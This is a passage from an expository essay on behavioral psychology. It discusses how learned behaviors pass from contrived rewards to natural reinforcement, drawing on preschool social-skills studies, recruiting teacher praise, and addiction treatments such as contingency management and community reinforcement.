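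Even this does not establish dependency, since she may tend to approach children who were about to speak to her anyway. Skinner's account of his pigeons implies that reinforcement doesn't require a strict dependency, but dependency does affect how far a teacher can trust the arrangement. If the girl gets her turns on the tricycle because she asks for them, they should keep coming as long as she asks, but if she gets them because a generous boy is nearby, they may stop when he moves to another group.

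A teacher also cannot assume that other children will respond well to good behavior. *Generalization and Maintenance of Prosocial Skills*, a 2026 literature review, reports that children seldom praise each other for prosocial acts such as sharing and helping, and that most of the reactions recorded among preschool peers were neutral or negative. A neutral reaction might still reinforce the behavior. If a girl offers a boy a toy and he takes it without a word, she still gets a chance to play with him, which may matter more to her than thanks. But these observations are a reason not to assume that children are naturally welcoming when measurements are missing.

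Kohler and Fowler (1985), in *Training prosocial behaviors to young children*, measured whether other children reciprocated. They worked with three young girls and trained two of them to invite classmates to play and to use polite phrases in conversation. After training, both girls directed more social behavior to their classmates, and they kept inviting them to play once the training had ended. The researchers had not trained the classmates, who returned these two girls' invitations of their own accord.

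Kohler and Fowler found that the third girl, whose classmates did not return her invitations, went on to make fewer of them. This result is more informative than another success would have been. All three girls had learned to invite, so a general tendency for trained behavior to linger cannot easily explain why only the two whose classmates returned their invitations kept making them.

The difference could still have come from the girls themselves. The third girl may have invited others at bad moments or in a tone they disliked, and she may have stopped because she found it unpleasant. Three children are too few to separate these explanations by comparison alone. The researchers therefore added an intervention for the group, and when they later discontinued it, the exchanges between the girl and her classmates partly persisted. This made the study somewhat more like an experiment, because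 the researchers had changed how the children interacted, not only how the girl behaved.

It is still unclear how returned invitations might keep children playing together. When a classmate says "Come and play" to a girl who invited her yesterday, she may be reinforcing yesterday's invitation, but she may also be prompting today's play. If returned invitations work as prompts, a girl might stop inviting a shy friend who enjoys her company but never asks first. If they work as reinforcers, she might continue as long as the friend says yes. Kohler and Fowler claimed only that reciprocity between children may help maintain play invitations over time.

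## How is a behavior handed over in practice?

The third girl in Kohler and Fowler's study learned to invite classmates who did not invite her back, and she invited them less often over time. Her trainers discovered the problem only after teaching her. A practitioner who plans a handover tries to find such problems beforehand, then teaches the behavior until it works in the everyday setting, and only then withdraws the contrived reinforcers. If the setting still does not respond, the practitioner can change the setting or teach the learner to prompt a response.

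### Choosing what to teach

Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin ran a token economy on a psychiatric ward, where patients earned tokens for useful acts and exchanged them for things they wanted. In *The Token Economy*, their 1968 book about this work, they proposed teaching only behaviors that will continue to be reinforced after training, which analysts call the relevance-of-behavior rule. Stokes and Baer thought that following this rule accomplished much of a handover by itself.

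Because the rule concerns the future, a practitioner can't confirm in advance that a behavior satisfies it, but can watch what happens when other people do the same thing in the same place. A nursery teacher might be choosing between teaching the girl to ask "Can I play?" and teaching her to bring something the game needs. The teacher watches other children for a week. Of 20 who ask, 8 get into the game, and of 20 who arrive with a spare bucket or offer to be a passenger on the bus, 15 do, so bringing something looks like the better choice.

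These invented figures could still mislead her. Perhaps the children who bring buckets are the most popular ones, and the others would have let them in even without buckets. She would learn more from watching children who are about as popular as the girl, such as a boy who joined the nursery last month.

Applied too literally, the rule would exclude many behaviors worth teaching. Nobody outside a classroom rewards a child for sounding out the letter "b", so the rule makes sense only for reading, the skill this leads to. Other behaviors never bring much reward. A man who takes tablets for high blood pressure feels no different afterward, and he cannot notice the stroke he avoids. His tablet-taking will be hard to hand over, as the rule predicts, but it is still worth teaching, with a plan for continuing support.

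### Teaching it well enough

Everyday settings reinforce a behavior only if it is done well enough to have its effect. A boy who orders lunch at a counter gets his sandwich if the server can hear him and he finishes before she turns to the next customer. His teacher may begin by praising a whispered "cheese", but a whisper won't get him a sandwich at a real counter, so she has to continue the training until a stranger would understand him.

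Handing over a behavior can take many steps. Horner (1971), in *Establishing use of crutches by a mentally retarded spina bifida child*, taught a five-year-old boy to walk with crutches. Spina bifida is a spinal defect, present from birth, that can weaken the legs. Horner first taught the boy to walk using parallel bars in six steps, demonstrating the movements and gradually demonstrating less. He then taught the boy to use crutches in ten more steps, physically guiding him at first and reducing the guidance as he improved.

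When Horner temporarily withheld the reinforcers during the work on the bars, the boy stopped using the bars. He resumed fully after Horner primed him. So walking between the bars did not sustain itself. This is not surprising, because the bars don't take a child to anything he wants. Crutches can take him to a toy or a window, but only once he is steady enough. If Horner had ended the program when the boy could walk on the bars, the boy would have learned a difficult skill that nothing in his daily life would reinforce.

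### Thinning the contrived reinforcers

Thinning means giving contrived reinforcers gradually less often while watching the rate of the behavior. A teacher might praise every approach in the first week, about one in three in the second, and only a few each morning in the third. If the girl's rate keeps falling after a cut in praise, the teacher returns to the previous schedule.

The table uses the earlier worked example to suggest what the teacher could learn from this. It compares the sparse yard, which has 20 competing reinforcers an hour, with the yard with the sandpit and puzzles, which has 35. Each figure is the rate, rounded to a whole number, at which the girl's approaches settle if the teacher keeps her praise at a given level for long enough.

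| Contrived reinforcers an hour | Approaches an hour, sparse yard | Approaches an hour, well-stocked yard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 10 | 35 | 23 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 |
| 3 | 27 | 13 |
| 1 | 23 | 2 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 |

When the teacher has cut back to three reinforcers an hour, the girl's approaches have fallen by about a third in the sparse yard and, for the girl in the well-stocked yard, by more than half. The steeper decline is a warning while the other children are still responding, so the teacher can put the puzzles away or teach the girl more before reducing reinforcement further. If she had stopped all her praise at once, she would have discovered the problem only when she found the girl alone again.

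In this model, though, thinning does not change the girl's final rate, and in yards close to the limit the teacher gets little warning that the behavior will stop. One contrived reinforcer an hour supports about 17 approaches in a yard with 24 competing reinforcers an hour, and about 14 in a yard with 26. When the teacher removes it, the girl in the first yard keeps approaching and the girl in the second stops. Thinned praise also delays extinction, so a teacher testing the trap has to watch for longer after the praise ends.

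When a program uses several supports, removing one at a time shows which of them the behavior still depends on. *The effect of self-recording on the classroom behavior of two eighth-grade students* describes a 1971 experiment in which a counselor gave a girl slips of paper for recording whether she was studying in history class. She studied more with the slips, less without them and more again when she got them back. Her teacher then began praising her more for studying, and she stopped using the slips without a significant drop in studying. The extra praise continued until a final phase. Replacing the slips with praise was a step toward a handover, since a history teacher can praise a pupil in the ordinary course of a lesson, while the slips depended on a counselor.

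After three preschoolers had learned to say what they would do and then do it, Guevremont and colleagues rewarded them less often and unpredictably, according to Behaviorist Book Club's summary, *Programming maintenance after correspondence training interventions with children*. The summary advises practitioners to thin praise in the same way while still asking the child to state the plan. This may be a sensible way to maintain a behavior with little effort, but as long as an adult has to ask for the plan each day, the behavior still depends on something the trainer arranged.

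### Traps built on a pupil's interests

The procedure so far has the teacher start with a skill and look for natural reinforcers. Sheila Alber and William Heward advised teachers to also look for something the pupil already loves and build the skill around it. Their 1996 article offered 25 behavioral traps of this kind. They wrote that an effective trap has bait the pupil can hardly resist, and that he can enter it with an easy response he already knows. Once he is inside, several connected reinforcers lead him to learn the target skills, extend them and keep using them. The trap also works for a long time because he seldom tires of it.

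Fishley (2021), in *Behavior Traps*, summarizes their five steps and their example of a fifth grader who struggled with reading and math. The teacher first identifies the "prey", the academic or social skills the pupil most needs, favoring those he will often have a chance to practice. She then finds the "bait" by watching what he does when he is alone, asking him or his parents, and letting him sample various things. The fifth grader's teacher noticed him alphabetizing baseball cards.

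The teacher sets the trap by putting the attractive materials where the pupil will come across them, perhaps through a club, a classroom job or the help of classmates. The boy calculated averages in math, wrote letters to his favorite players and located their hometowns in geography. To maintain the trap, the teacher starts small, varies the activities and pauses them occasionally. She measures the target skills often and directly, and changes the trap or sets another if they are not improving.

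The advice to vary the activities and rest the trap seems to conflict with the claim that pupils seldom tire of it. Perhaps a boy tires of worksheets about baseball but not of baseball itself. The example also doesn't show how far the teacher has handed over the boy's reading. He loved baseball before she made use of it and will probably still love it after he leaves her class. If he starts reading match reports at home to follow his team, their content reinforces his reading and he has entered a trap in Baer and Wolf's sense. If he reads about baseball only because his teacher keeps assigning it, his interest makes her assignments more effective, but next year's teacher will have to do the same work or he will stop reading.

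### Teaching learners to recruit reinforcement

Sometimes people would gladly reinforce a behavior but do not notice it. A teacher with 25 pupils is likely to miss the one who has quietly finished his spelling. Alber and Heward (2000), in *Teaching Students to Recruit Positive Attention*, call the natural contingency in such a classroom "asleep" and argue that the pupil can wake it. Recruiting means teaching learners to prompt other people for reinforcement they would otherwise seldom give.

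In an early study, *Self-recording in training girls to increase work and evoke staff praise*, Seymour and Stokes (1976) worked with four adolescent girls in a maximum-security institution for offenders. They chose girls who had not responded to the staff's token program. A therapist saw the girls outside their vocational training sessions and taught them to record their own work. A few days after a girl's work had increased, the therapist also had her record her cues, which were comments likely to draw praise from the staff. The therapist gave tokens for the work and cues that the girls recorded.

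The order of the training matters because a supervisor will probably criticize a girl who calls them over when she has little work to show. The therapist improved the girl's work first, so the staff had something they could honestly praise.

Seymour and Stokes used a multiple-baseline design, in which researchers start the same treatment at different times in different settings or with different people. Each girl attended two or three training settings a day and began recording her work in one setting, then in the next. If she works more in each setting just after she starts recording there, a general change such as a better mood is an unlikely explanation. The design suits skills that a researcher would not want to remove for a test.

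Three of the girls worked more and gave more cues, and the staff praised them at higher rates. These changes persisted through short follow-up periods when the therapist gave no tokens for the records. The fourth girl's work did not improve, so the therapist ended her self-recording and never taught her to cue.

A year later, Stokes and Baer cautioned that the study, which Stokes had co-written, had ended too early to show whether the praise would sustain itself. The girls had to keep finding the praise worth working and asking for, which was uncertain because they had been indifferent to the staff's tokens. The staff also had to keep finding the girls' work worth praising after the novelty had gone. The study included only a few days without tokens, which was too short a time to show whether either would happen.

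In 1978, Stokes, Fowler and Baer taught recruiting to eight preschool children aged four to six, four of whom they described as normal and four as deviant. The children learned to judge the quality of their own academic work and then prompt their teachers to comment on it. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary, *Training preschool children to recruit natural communities of reinforcement*, the children marked their work with a smiling or frowning face and handed it over with the words "Look, I did good work." The summary also reports a threefold increase in teacher praise, but this figure needs caution because the study's own abstract reports an increase without giving its size.

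The children did not at first use these skills with other teachers they met during the same period. They recruited more praise from those teachers only after the experimenter trained them to do so, and a multiple-baseline design across the children tested this extra training. Recruiting is itself a trained behavior, so like the behaviors it is meant to support, it can fail to carry over beyond the training setting.

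Judging the work first serves the same purpose as it did for the institutionalized girls. If a child held up every drawing and each teacher politely praised it, the praise would reinforce holding up drawings, whatever their quality, and might not improve the child's work. If the child shows only drawings that meet a standard, the praise also reinforces good work. The arrangement therefore depends on the child continuing to judge the drawings honestly after the experimenter has left.

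Later studies tested recruiting in ordinary lessons. In *Teaching Elementary Students with Developmental Disabilities to Recruit Teacher Attention*, Craft, Alber and Heward (1998) trained four fourth graders to show their spelling work to the teacher two or three times a session and say something like "How am I doing?" The training, held in the special education classroom, used modeling, role playing, error correction and praise. The pupils then recruited more often in their general education classroom and received more praise there. They also completed more of their worksheets and spelled more accurately.

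The gain in spelling makes the result more valuable than a rise in praise alone, but it does not show that praise caused the gain. A teacher who looks at a worksheet may also point out a mistake. In Alber, Heward and Hippler (1998), *Teaching Middle School Students with Learning Disabilities to Recruit Positive Teacher Attention*, recruitment training increased both praise and instructional feedback, and pupils' workbook answers became more accurate. A pupil might also finish more items because she plans to show them to someone. The explanation hardly matters to a classroom teacher, but it matters for a handover because a pupil who recruits attention to get help may stop once the work becomes easy.

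Recruiting praise does not help everyone. Behaviorist Book Club also summarizes a study of three workers who learned to recruit it on the job. Two made more items afterward and the third made fewer, although both staff and workers judged the plan easy and fair. The third worker may have spent work time asking for praise, or disliked the attention, but the study is too small to establish the reason.

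Requests for attention could also become a nuisance if more pupils made them. If each of 25 pupils approached the teacher three times in a half-hour lesson, she would have a request every 24 seconds. Craft and colleagues avoided this by training only four pupils and setting a modest number of requests. Teachers can also teach children when to ask. In *The Effectiveness of and Preschoolers' Preferences for Variations of Multiple-Schedule Arrangements*, Tiger, Hanley and Heal (2006) describe a procedure that alternates periods when every request earns attention with periods when none does, with a different continuous signal for each. A teacher could hang up a green card when she is free and a red one when she is teaching. The children learn to save their requests for the green card, which makes her more likely to still welcome them later in the school year.

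### Changing the setting

Recruiting works only where somebody is willing to respond. In other places, people support the behavior the learner should be giving up, often out of kindness. A boy who can walk on crutches has little reason to use them if an adult brings a wheelchair whenever he needs to go somewhere, because the wheelchair gets him there just as reliably and with much less effort.

Horner therefore also changed the boy's daily routine. His caregivers stopped offering him the wheelchair, so he had to walk on his crutches to get where he wanted to go. Nobody had to add a reinforcer, because lunch and toys were already part of his day and he now had to walk to get to them.

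Stolz and Wolf (1969) taught visual discriminations to an adolescent with an intellectual disability whom others took to be blind. Here too, the handover required the people around him to change their behavior, because a person has little reason to look where he is going if others guide and serve him as if he were blind.

Stokes and Baer cited both cases in their review but cautioned that neither study had shown what maintained the change. The boy may have kept walking because it got him where he wanted to go, as the redesign was meant to ensure. Or he may have walked for the attention of delighted adults, which could fade as they got used to seeing him walk. An experimenter could learn more by having the caregivers offer the wheelchair again on some days, or by asking them to say nothing about his walking for a week. If he still chose the crutches when the chair was available, walking would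 have advantages of its own for him, and the handover would no longer depend on everyone withholding the chair.

That dependence is the practical weakness of a redesigned setting. A hurried new staff member can quickly undo it by pushing the boy to lunch. It helps if the trainer works with the people who will be there later. *Behavior therapy in a gait-training program for a child with myelomeningocele*, a case report on a four-and-a-half-year-old with a severe form of spina bifida, gives an example. The program reinforced walking with braces and crutches first in the clinic and then in the child's home, where the family could see what the child could do.

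Withholding help also raises an ethical question that praise does not. A wheelchair is a reasonable way to get about, and it may be the better one for a child who tires quickly or is in pain. The caregivers were justified in no longer pushing the boy only if he could walk the distances safely, so a practitioner has to judge how well a child walks before asking anyone to stop pushing the wheelchair.

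## Does the behavior last once contrived rewards stop?

Seymour and Stokes's follow-up was too short to show whether staff praise would sustain the adolescent girls' work. We need studies that checked the behavior again well after the contrived rewards had stopped, ideally with the trainer out of sight, to estimate how often behavior lasts when it is left to natural reinforcement.

### How often researchers check

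Evelin Arredulfo, Ciobha McKeown and Matthew Morrison looked for such checks in their 2026 review, *Generalization and Maintenance of Prosocial Skills*. They found 74 experiments, the earliest from 1976, that taught prosocial skills, which are voluntary acts meant to benefit someone else, such as sharing and helping. In 19 of these, the researchers assessed neither generalization nor maintenance, so we know that the participants learned the skill but not whether they still used it a month later.

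The reviewers sorted the other 55 articles by the methods Stokes and Baer described in 1977. They classed 23 articles (42%) as introducing learners to natural maintaining contingencies, the method in which natural rewards take over from contrived ones. In 17 (31%), the researchers used "train and hope" for maintenance. They typically stopped teaching once participants met a set standard and checked later how much of the behavior remained.

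The 42% is less encouraging than it looks because the reviewers used a generous rule. They counted an article if the researchers had withheld or thinned extra reinforcement before the assessment, or if they had taught people such as parents, teachers or siblings to respond more to the behavior. Suppose a researcher gives a boy tokens for sharing his crayons, stops the tokens, and tests him a week later. Stopping the tokens is also how extinction begins, but it could count as an introduction to natural contingencies even if no other child thanked him or shared anything in return.

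Teaching other people to respond comes closer to a handover. In one of the studies, the researchers taught classmates to praise participants for prosocial acts. That praise was contrived at first, and it could sustain the behavior only if the classmates kept giving it after the researchers left. The 42% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of handovers. The true share is probably lower, but estimating it would require checking the 23 articles for what the other people in each setting did.

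The reviewers counted how often researchers used each method but did not assess how well it worked, so their counts are not evidence that behavior lasted longer in the 23 studies than in the 17 in which researchers trained and hoped.

They also point to a natural reinforcer that researchers could miss if they recorded only praise and thanks. A child who shares gives something up, but adults or other children may scold a child who refuses. A girl may hand over half her biscuit so that nobody calls her mean. If so, negative reinforcement is helping to maintain her sharing, and she may keep sharing long after the trainer has gone.

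In 36 of the 55 articles (65%), an experimenter was present when the researchers assessed generalization or maintenance. The reviewers counted any member of the research team as an experimenter, even someone who only took measurements, but not the parents, teachers and classmates whom the researchers had trained. An experimenter's presence can itself prompt the behavior, so in some of these assessments the children probably showed it more than they would on an ordinary day. Only 18 articles stated that no experimenter was present, which is about a quarter of the 74 experiments the reviewers started with.

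The timing of the checks varied too, from one week to several months after the intervention, and the field has no agreed standard. The reviewers doubted that a one-week check could measure long-term maintenance and recommended several checks over a longer period. In the earlier example, a week of observation was not enough to tell which girl would keep playing and which would soon stop.

According to an abstract reproduced on Behaviorist Book Club's *Generalization in social behavior research with children and youth*, Landrum and colleagues similarly concluded in 1992 that researchers studying pupils with emotional or behavioral disorders too rarely examined generalization, and that those who did relied on the least analytic approaches. More recently, Arredulfo and colleagues found that over the last 13 years the number of prosocial experiments grew faster than the number that assessed generalization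 or maintenance.

### When other children respond

In 1987, Scott McConnell proposed that a newly learned social behavior persists when other children's natural responses come to control it. This entrapment hypothesis applies Baer and Wolf's trap to social skills training. It predicts that skills will fade after training unless other children respond to them. McConnell advised trainers to choose skills that other children are likely to reciprocate.

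The results for Kohler and Fowler's three girls fit the prediction, since only the girl whose classmates did not invite her back began to invite them less often. Other studies are harder to interpret. In *Social Skills Training with Children: Proceed with Caution* (1982), Berler, Gross and Drabman trained children with poor social skills, who improved in role-play but not at school.

This result shows the risk of judging a program by how children perform in the training room. It is weaker evidence about traps, because a trap can work only after the child makes the entry response where the other children are. If a boy greets an actor politely in a clinic but says nothing on the playground, his classmates have no greeting to reinforce, and we can't tell whether they would have welcomed him or ignored him.

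A 1970 experiment, whose abstract Behaviorist Book Club reproduces, overcame that obstacle. The researchers worked with two withdrawn children who had severe intellectual disabilities. Over 30 half-hour sessions, they gave the children food and praise for rolling a ball and passing blocks to each other. The children gradually became more sociable in a situation without training and also responded to children who had taken no part in the training. When the researchers ended the reinforcement, the children's social behavior fell markedly.

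So behavior can spread to new places and people without lasting, as Koegel and Rincover also found. McConnell's hypothesis would explain the decline if other children seldom responded to these two children. The two may also have found company less reinforcing than most children do.

### Leaving treatment for home or an institution

*Some generalization and follow-up measures on autistic children in behavior therapy* (Lovaas, Koegel and colleagues, 1973) reports a longer follow-up of 20 autistic children, most of whom had severe difficulties and a very poor outlook when they arrived for treatment. During treatment, the children spoke and played more appropriately and spent less time repeating movements or echoing other people's words. The researchers measured them again one to four years later.

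By then, the children who had gone home to parents trained in behavior therapy had continued to improve, while those who had gone to institutions had lost ground. When the researchers briefly resumed therapy with the institutionalized children, their earlier gains returned, but only temporarily.

The children were not randomly assigned to go home or to an institution, so other differences could explain some of the gap between the groups. Families who could keep a child at home and learn the therapy may have differed from other families in money, health or patience, and the children who entered institutions may have been harder to care for.

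The institutionalized children's gains returned when therapy resumed. A short period of therapy should not have restored them if the children had got worse because of an illness or had permanently lost the skills. The result resembles the last stage of a reversal design. It suggests that these children could still do what they had learned and that the institution gave them too little reason to do it.

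It is less clear that the children who went home show a successful handover. Their parents had learned to do what the therapists did, so in one sense the treatment never ended. But a mother who has learned to answer her son's attempts at speech may go on doing so for years after the therapists leave. She was not already a natural community for him, as the nursery children were for the girl, because the therapists first had to teach her. The follow-up therefore supports preparing the people around the learner, but it provides little evidence about how often an unprepared setting will sustain a behavior.

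Another way to maintain a skill is to repeat some of the teaching. In some of the prosocial studies, researchers gave a short booster session when the behavior faded. One participant, John, responded inconsistently to compliments after training, and a booster that also taught him to monitor himself brought him back to the required standard. A yearly booster may take little effort and be worthwhile, but if John needs one whenever the behavior fades, the behavior still depends on the trainers.

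### Rewards for staying off drugs

The studies above involved few learners. Addiction treatment provides a much larger test, because researchers have randomly assigned thousands of patients to different treatments and checked their urine for drugs afterward.

One of these treatments, contingency management, uses contrived reinforcers, such as a voucher or a chance to win a prize, to reward patients who provide a drug-free sample. It works well while the rewards continue. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder*, a meta-analysis, reports an effect on abstinence from stimulants large enough that about 76% of treated patients did better than the average patient in the comparison groups.

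In another treatment, the community reinforcement approach, therapists look for reinforcers in the client's own life. Nathan Azrin, who had earlier run the token economy with Ayllon, introduced it with George Hunt in 1973 for people dependent on alcohol. *Cognitive-Behavioral Approaches to Alcoholism Treatment* describes its chief goal as a sober way of life so rewarding that clients will want to keep it up. They would then lose company and support they value if they drank.

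Herrnstein's equation shows why the two treatments might differ in how long they last. Suppose a man gets 20 reinforcers a week from drinking and 20 from everything else. The equation predicts that drinking will make up half of his behavior. If other reinforcers rise to 60 a week, drinking falls to a quarter, even though he enjoys it as much as before. Vouchers could supply the extra 40, but drinking should return to half when the clinic stops issuing them. If a job and new friends supply the 40 instead, drinking should stay at a quarter for as long as he keeps them.

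A therapist using community reinforcement first finds out what drinking does for the client. Meyers, Roozen and Smith (2011), in *The Community Reinforcement Approach*, give the example of a man who drinks every day after work. Drinking relieves his stress, and he enjoys laughing with people who understand how unpleasant his job is. The therapist tries to find him company and relief somewhere else, rather than just telling him to take up a hobby, and looks at what makes the job so stressful.

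*The Community-Reinforcement Approach* (Miller, Meyers and Hiller-Sturmhöfel, 1999) describes activity sampling, in which therapist and client plan where, when and with whom the client will try an activity before the next session. Going to a sports club once is an entry response. If the client likes the people there, they may give him reasons to return that the therapist could not supply. The treatment can also include help finding work, couples counseling and practice in refusing drinks.

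Miller and colleagues report that in the first trial, hospital patients who received community reinforcement drank much less and worked more days than those who received the usual treatment. The two groups hardly overlapped on several measures. Azrin then improved the treatment, and in a later trial, patients who received it drank on 2% of days over six months, compared with 55% in the standard group.

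This second difference reflects more than natural reinforcers, because one of the improvements was supervised use of disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill if they drink. A man who stays sober because his wife watches him take a tablet each morning is responding to a consequence that the clinic arranged, and he may drink again when he stops taking it.

Miller and colleagues describe a simpler test, in which clients with access to an alcohol-free social club did better than clients without it. Somebody has to run the club, but its members may keep each other company for years.

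A larger trial in the 1990s had mixed results. Meyers and colleagues report that community reinforcement did better on the immediate outcome, and they suggest two reasons the trial may have obscured its benefits. The comparison treatment included a community reinforcement procedure, and more of its patients had agreed to take disulfiram. These explanations are plausible, but Robert Meyers co-wrote both reviews and has spent much of his career on this treatment, so an analysis by a separate team is useful.

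### Vouchers, community reinforcement and both together

De Crescenzo, Ciabattini and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of psychosocial interventions*, combined 50 randomized trials of 6,942 people addicted to cocaine or amphetamines. They used a network meta-analysis, which can compare two treatments that no trial has tested against each other by using trials that tested each against a third. The median treatment lasted 12 weeks, and researchers in 37 trials followed patients after treatment, for about 41 weeks on average.

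The table shows how many patients clinicians would have to treat for one more patient to be abstinent than under usual care. Lower numbers are better.

| Treatment | At 12 weeks | At end of treatment | At longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency management alone | 5.2 | 5.4 | No reliable difference |
| Community reinforcement alone | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | 4.1 |
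| Both together | 2.1 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

These results are close to what the theory of handover predicts. Contingency management alone helped while the rewards continued, but its advantage was no longer reliable at the last follow-up. Community reinforcement alone had no reliable benefit during treatment but had one later, which would make sense if patients need months to find work or make friends. Patients who received both treatments did better than those in usual care throughout. At the longest follow-up, they also did better than those who received contingency management alone.

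The analysis also shows that the rewards worked as reinforcers, because patients who received them regardless of their sample results did not become more abstinent than patients in usual care. The later fading of the benefit is therefore evidence about what happens when effective rewards stop.

But both long-term comparisons with usual care are indirect, and the estimates are imprecise. None of the 50 trials compared community reinforcement alone with usual care. Only one, with 96 patients, compared the combination with usual care, and the researchers did not follow the patients up after treatment. For community reinforcement alone, the data fit any number from about 2 to 36 patients.

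De Crescenzo and colleagues also counted patients who dropped out as not abstinent, a common precaution because dropouts have often relapsed. This favors treatments that patients stay in, and the combination had far fewer dropouts than usual care. Community reinforcement also lasted 24 weeks in these trials, twice the median, so its patients may have done better later partly because they had spent longer in treatment.

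One trial in the analysis gave 100 patients either contingency management alone or contingency management combined with community reinforcement, both for 24 weeks, so the treatments did not differ in length. Meyers and colleagues, describing what is probably the same trial, report that patients who received the combination stayed in treatment longer, were more often employed and used less cocaine, "at least during the treatment phase". Because this is the most direct comparison available, that qualification is a reason to doubt that the combination has a lasting advantage over vouchers. However, Meyers and colleagues also cite a study of cannabis users in which long-term results favored the combination.

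Even a lasting advantage would not prove that natural reinforcers produced it. Community reinforcement brings people into contact with rewarding company, but it also teaches them to solve problems and refuse drugs. A patient might stay abstinent because he learned to say no to his dealer, even if his social life has not improved. To test the trap directly, researchers would have to measure how much reinforcement patients get from work, family and friends, and check whether those who get more are more likely to stay abstinent.

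### Why the benefits of vouchers sometimes last

Later work casts some doubt on the finding that vouchers alone have no lasting effect. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement*, a 2026 report of a Canadian trial, cites a recent meta-analysis in which patients were more likely to be abstinent one year after contingency management than after other treatments, including cognitive behavioral therapy. De Crescenzo and colleagues looked only at stimulants and split their trials among many treatments, so they may have missed a small lasting benefit.

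Results differ between individual trials. *Contingency Management interventions for non-prescribed drug use during treatment for opiate addiction* includes a small trial in which five participants relapsed after the rewards ended, generally within the first week. *Feasibility and acceptability of strategies aiming to increase smoking cessation rates*, a 2026 review, describes a trial with 70 homeless smokers. Rewarded participants stayed off cigarettes for longer at first, but six months after the program their abstinence rate was similar to the comparison group's.

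*Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* describes another trial, which assigned patients who had begun treatment for cocaine use to receive rewards for abstinence, cognitive behavioral therapy, both or neither. The rewards ran for 12 weeks, and patients who received them still benefited over an 18-month follow-up. Patients who received both did best. They could earn rewards only if they attended their therapy sessions, so the rewards may have helped partly by getting them to attend.

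A behavioral trap could explain why a purely contrived reward sometimes has a lasting effect. If a woman stays off cocaine for three months to earn vouchers, her sister may start inviting her to dinner again, and she may be able to keep a job. These unplanned consequences may be enough to keep her abstinent when the vouchers end. A homeless smoker who gives up cigarettes may see no comparable change in his daily life. If this is right, the effect of vouchers alone should last longest for patients who still have something to return to, such as family or a job. The average result would then depend on how many such patients the researchers recruited.

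*Behavioral Treatments for Alcohol Use Disorder and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* describes combined programs that offer external rewards such as money at first and rely more on family and recreation later. The money keeps patients sober long enough for the other reinforcers to start working.

Clinicians can also continue the rewards for longer. In a trial by Kirby and colleagues, which *Impact of Continuing Care* also describes, some patients on methadone received rewards for cocaine abstinence for 12 weeks and others for 36. The 36-week group provided more cocaine-free samples from week 24 to week 36. For a dangerous addiction, that may well justify the expense, but it doesn't show that natural reinforcers had taken over, because those patients were still earning rewards.

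### Does reward spoil natural interest?

The worst outcome discussed so far is that the behavior returns to its starting level when the rewards end. Some psychologists argue that contrived rewards can do more harm than this, by damaging the natural interest that the handover to natural rewards relies on. If a teacher's rewards make drawing less enjoyable for a child, the child will draw less after the program than if she had never been rewarded.

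Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published the best-known evidence in 1973. They chose preschool children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens and promised some of them a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon for drawing. Others received the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest received nothing. A week or two later, the children could use the pens during free play, with no reward. Those who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with about 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had received a surprise certificate.

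The harm came from drawing in order to get a certificate, since the surprise group also received one and was not harmed. Lepper and colleagues suggested that a child who draws for a prize comes to see drawing as something she does for prizes, and so has less reason to draw when there are none.

Later researchers disagreed about how widely this applies. In a 1994 meta-analysis of 96 experiments, Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded that reward does not generally reduce interest. They did find a reduction when experimenters promised people a tangible reward for doing a task, regardless of how well they did it. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed 128 experiments in 1999 and found that expected tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on an interesting task, even when the reward depended on finishing the task or doing it well. They also found that praise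 tended to increase later interest among college students, but not reliably among children.

Much of the disagreement came from how the researchers combined the experiments. Deci and colleagues objected that Cameron and Pierce had pooled interesting tasks with dull ones, so gains on the dull tasks could hide losses on the interesting ones. In 2001, Cameron, Banko and Pierce separated the two and found that rewards increased the time people later spent on dull tasks, but some tangible rewards reduced the time they later spent on tasks they already liked.

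This distinction means that the risk of rewards reducing interest largely doesn't apply to behavioral traps, because teachers normally use them when a learner shows almost no initial interest. The three-year-old in Buell and colleagues' study almost never used the outdoor equipment before her teachers intervened, so praise could hardly have reduced her use of it. Lepper and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately chose children who already drew often and enjoyed it.

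The protection is weaker for traps that start from something a pupil already loves. The fifth grader with the baseball cards had the kind of strong interest that the experiments suggest rewards can weaken. If his teacher promises him a prize for every page of baseball arithmetic, he may start to treat baseball as schoolwork. She would do better to let him work out his favorite players' averages without a prize, since the cards are enough to get him started.

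Interest can also grow during training. The girl at the edge of the nursery yard may care little for group games in September and love them by November. If her teachers are still giving her stickers for joining in, they are rewarding something she would do anyway, and Lepper and colleagues found harm in that situation. The worked example treated extra reinforcement as unnecessary once she had passed the threshold, but the experiments on interest suggest that extra tangible rewards could also reduce her interest in the games. Her teachers therefore have a reason to thin the rewards as soon as she starts to enjoy playing.

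The addiction trials roughly test how serious this danger is, since vouchers are tangible, expected and often worth a good deal of money. If vouchers had undermined patients' own reasons for staying off drugs, those who received them should have relapsed more than others once the payments ended. De Crescenzo and colleagues reported a fading benefit rather than a harm. Adding vouchers to community reinforcement did not cancel its long-term benefit either, since the estimates with and without vouchers were very similar. However, most of these patients had not been enjoying abstinence when the payments began, so the trials are weaker evidence that it is safe to pay people for something they already like to do.

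## When do everyday consequences sustain harmful behavior or wear down good behavior?

A behavioral trap can sustain behavior that harms the person in it or others. A man who enters treatment for drinking may already belong to a natural community of reinforcement. His friends at the bar save him a seat, laugh at his stories and buy him a round, all without a therapist arranging it. If he has drunk with them four nights a week for 20 years, their company has helped sustain his drinking, much as Baer and Wolf hoped other children would sustain a lonely preschooler's play. Communities strengthen whatever behavior their members reinforce, so a practitioner needs to find out what a particular group rewards before sending a learner into it.

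### Delinquent talk in institutions

In three studies of institutions for delinquent children, Buehler, Patterson and Furniss (1966), in *The reinforcement of behavior in institutional settings*, observed and coded how inmates and staff responded to each other. They concluded that life in a correctional institution tends to reinforce delinquent responses and punish socially conforming ones. The reinforcement for delinquency tended to be nonverbal. For example, other girls might grin when a girl boasts about a theft and roll their eyes when she says she likes her teacher.

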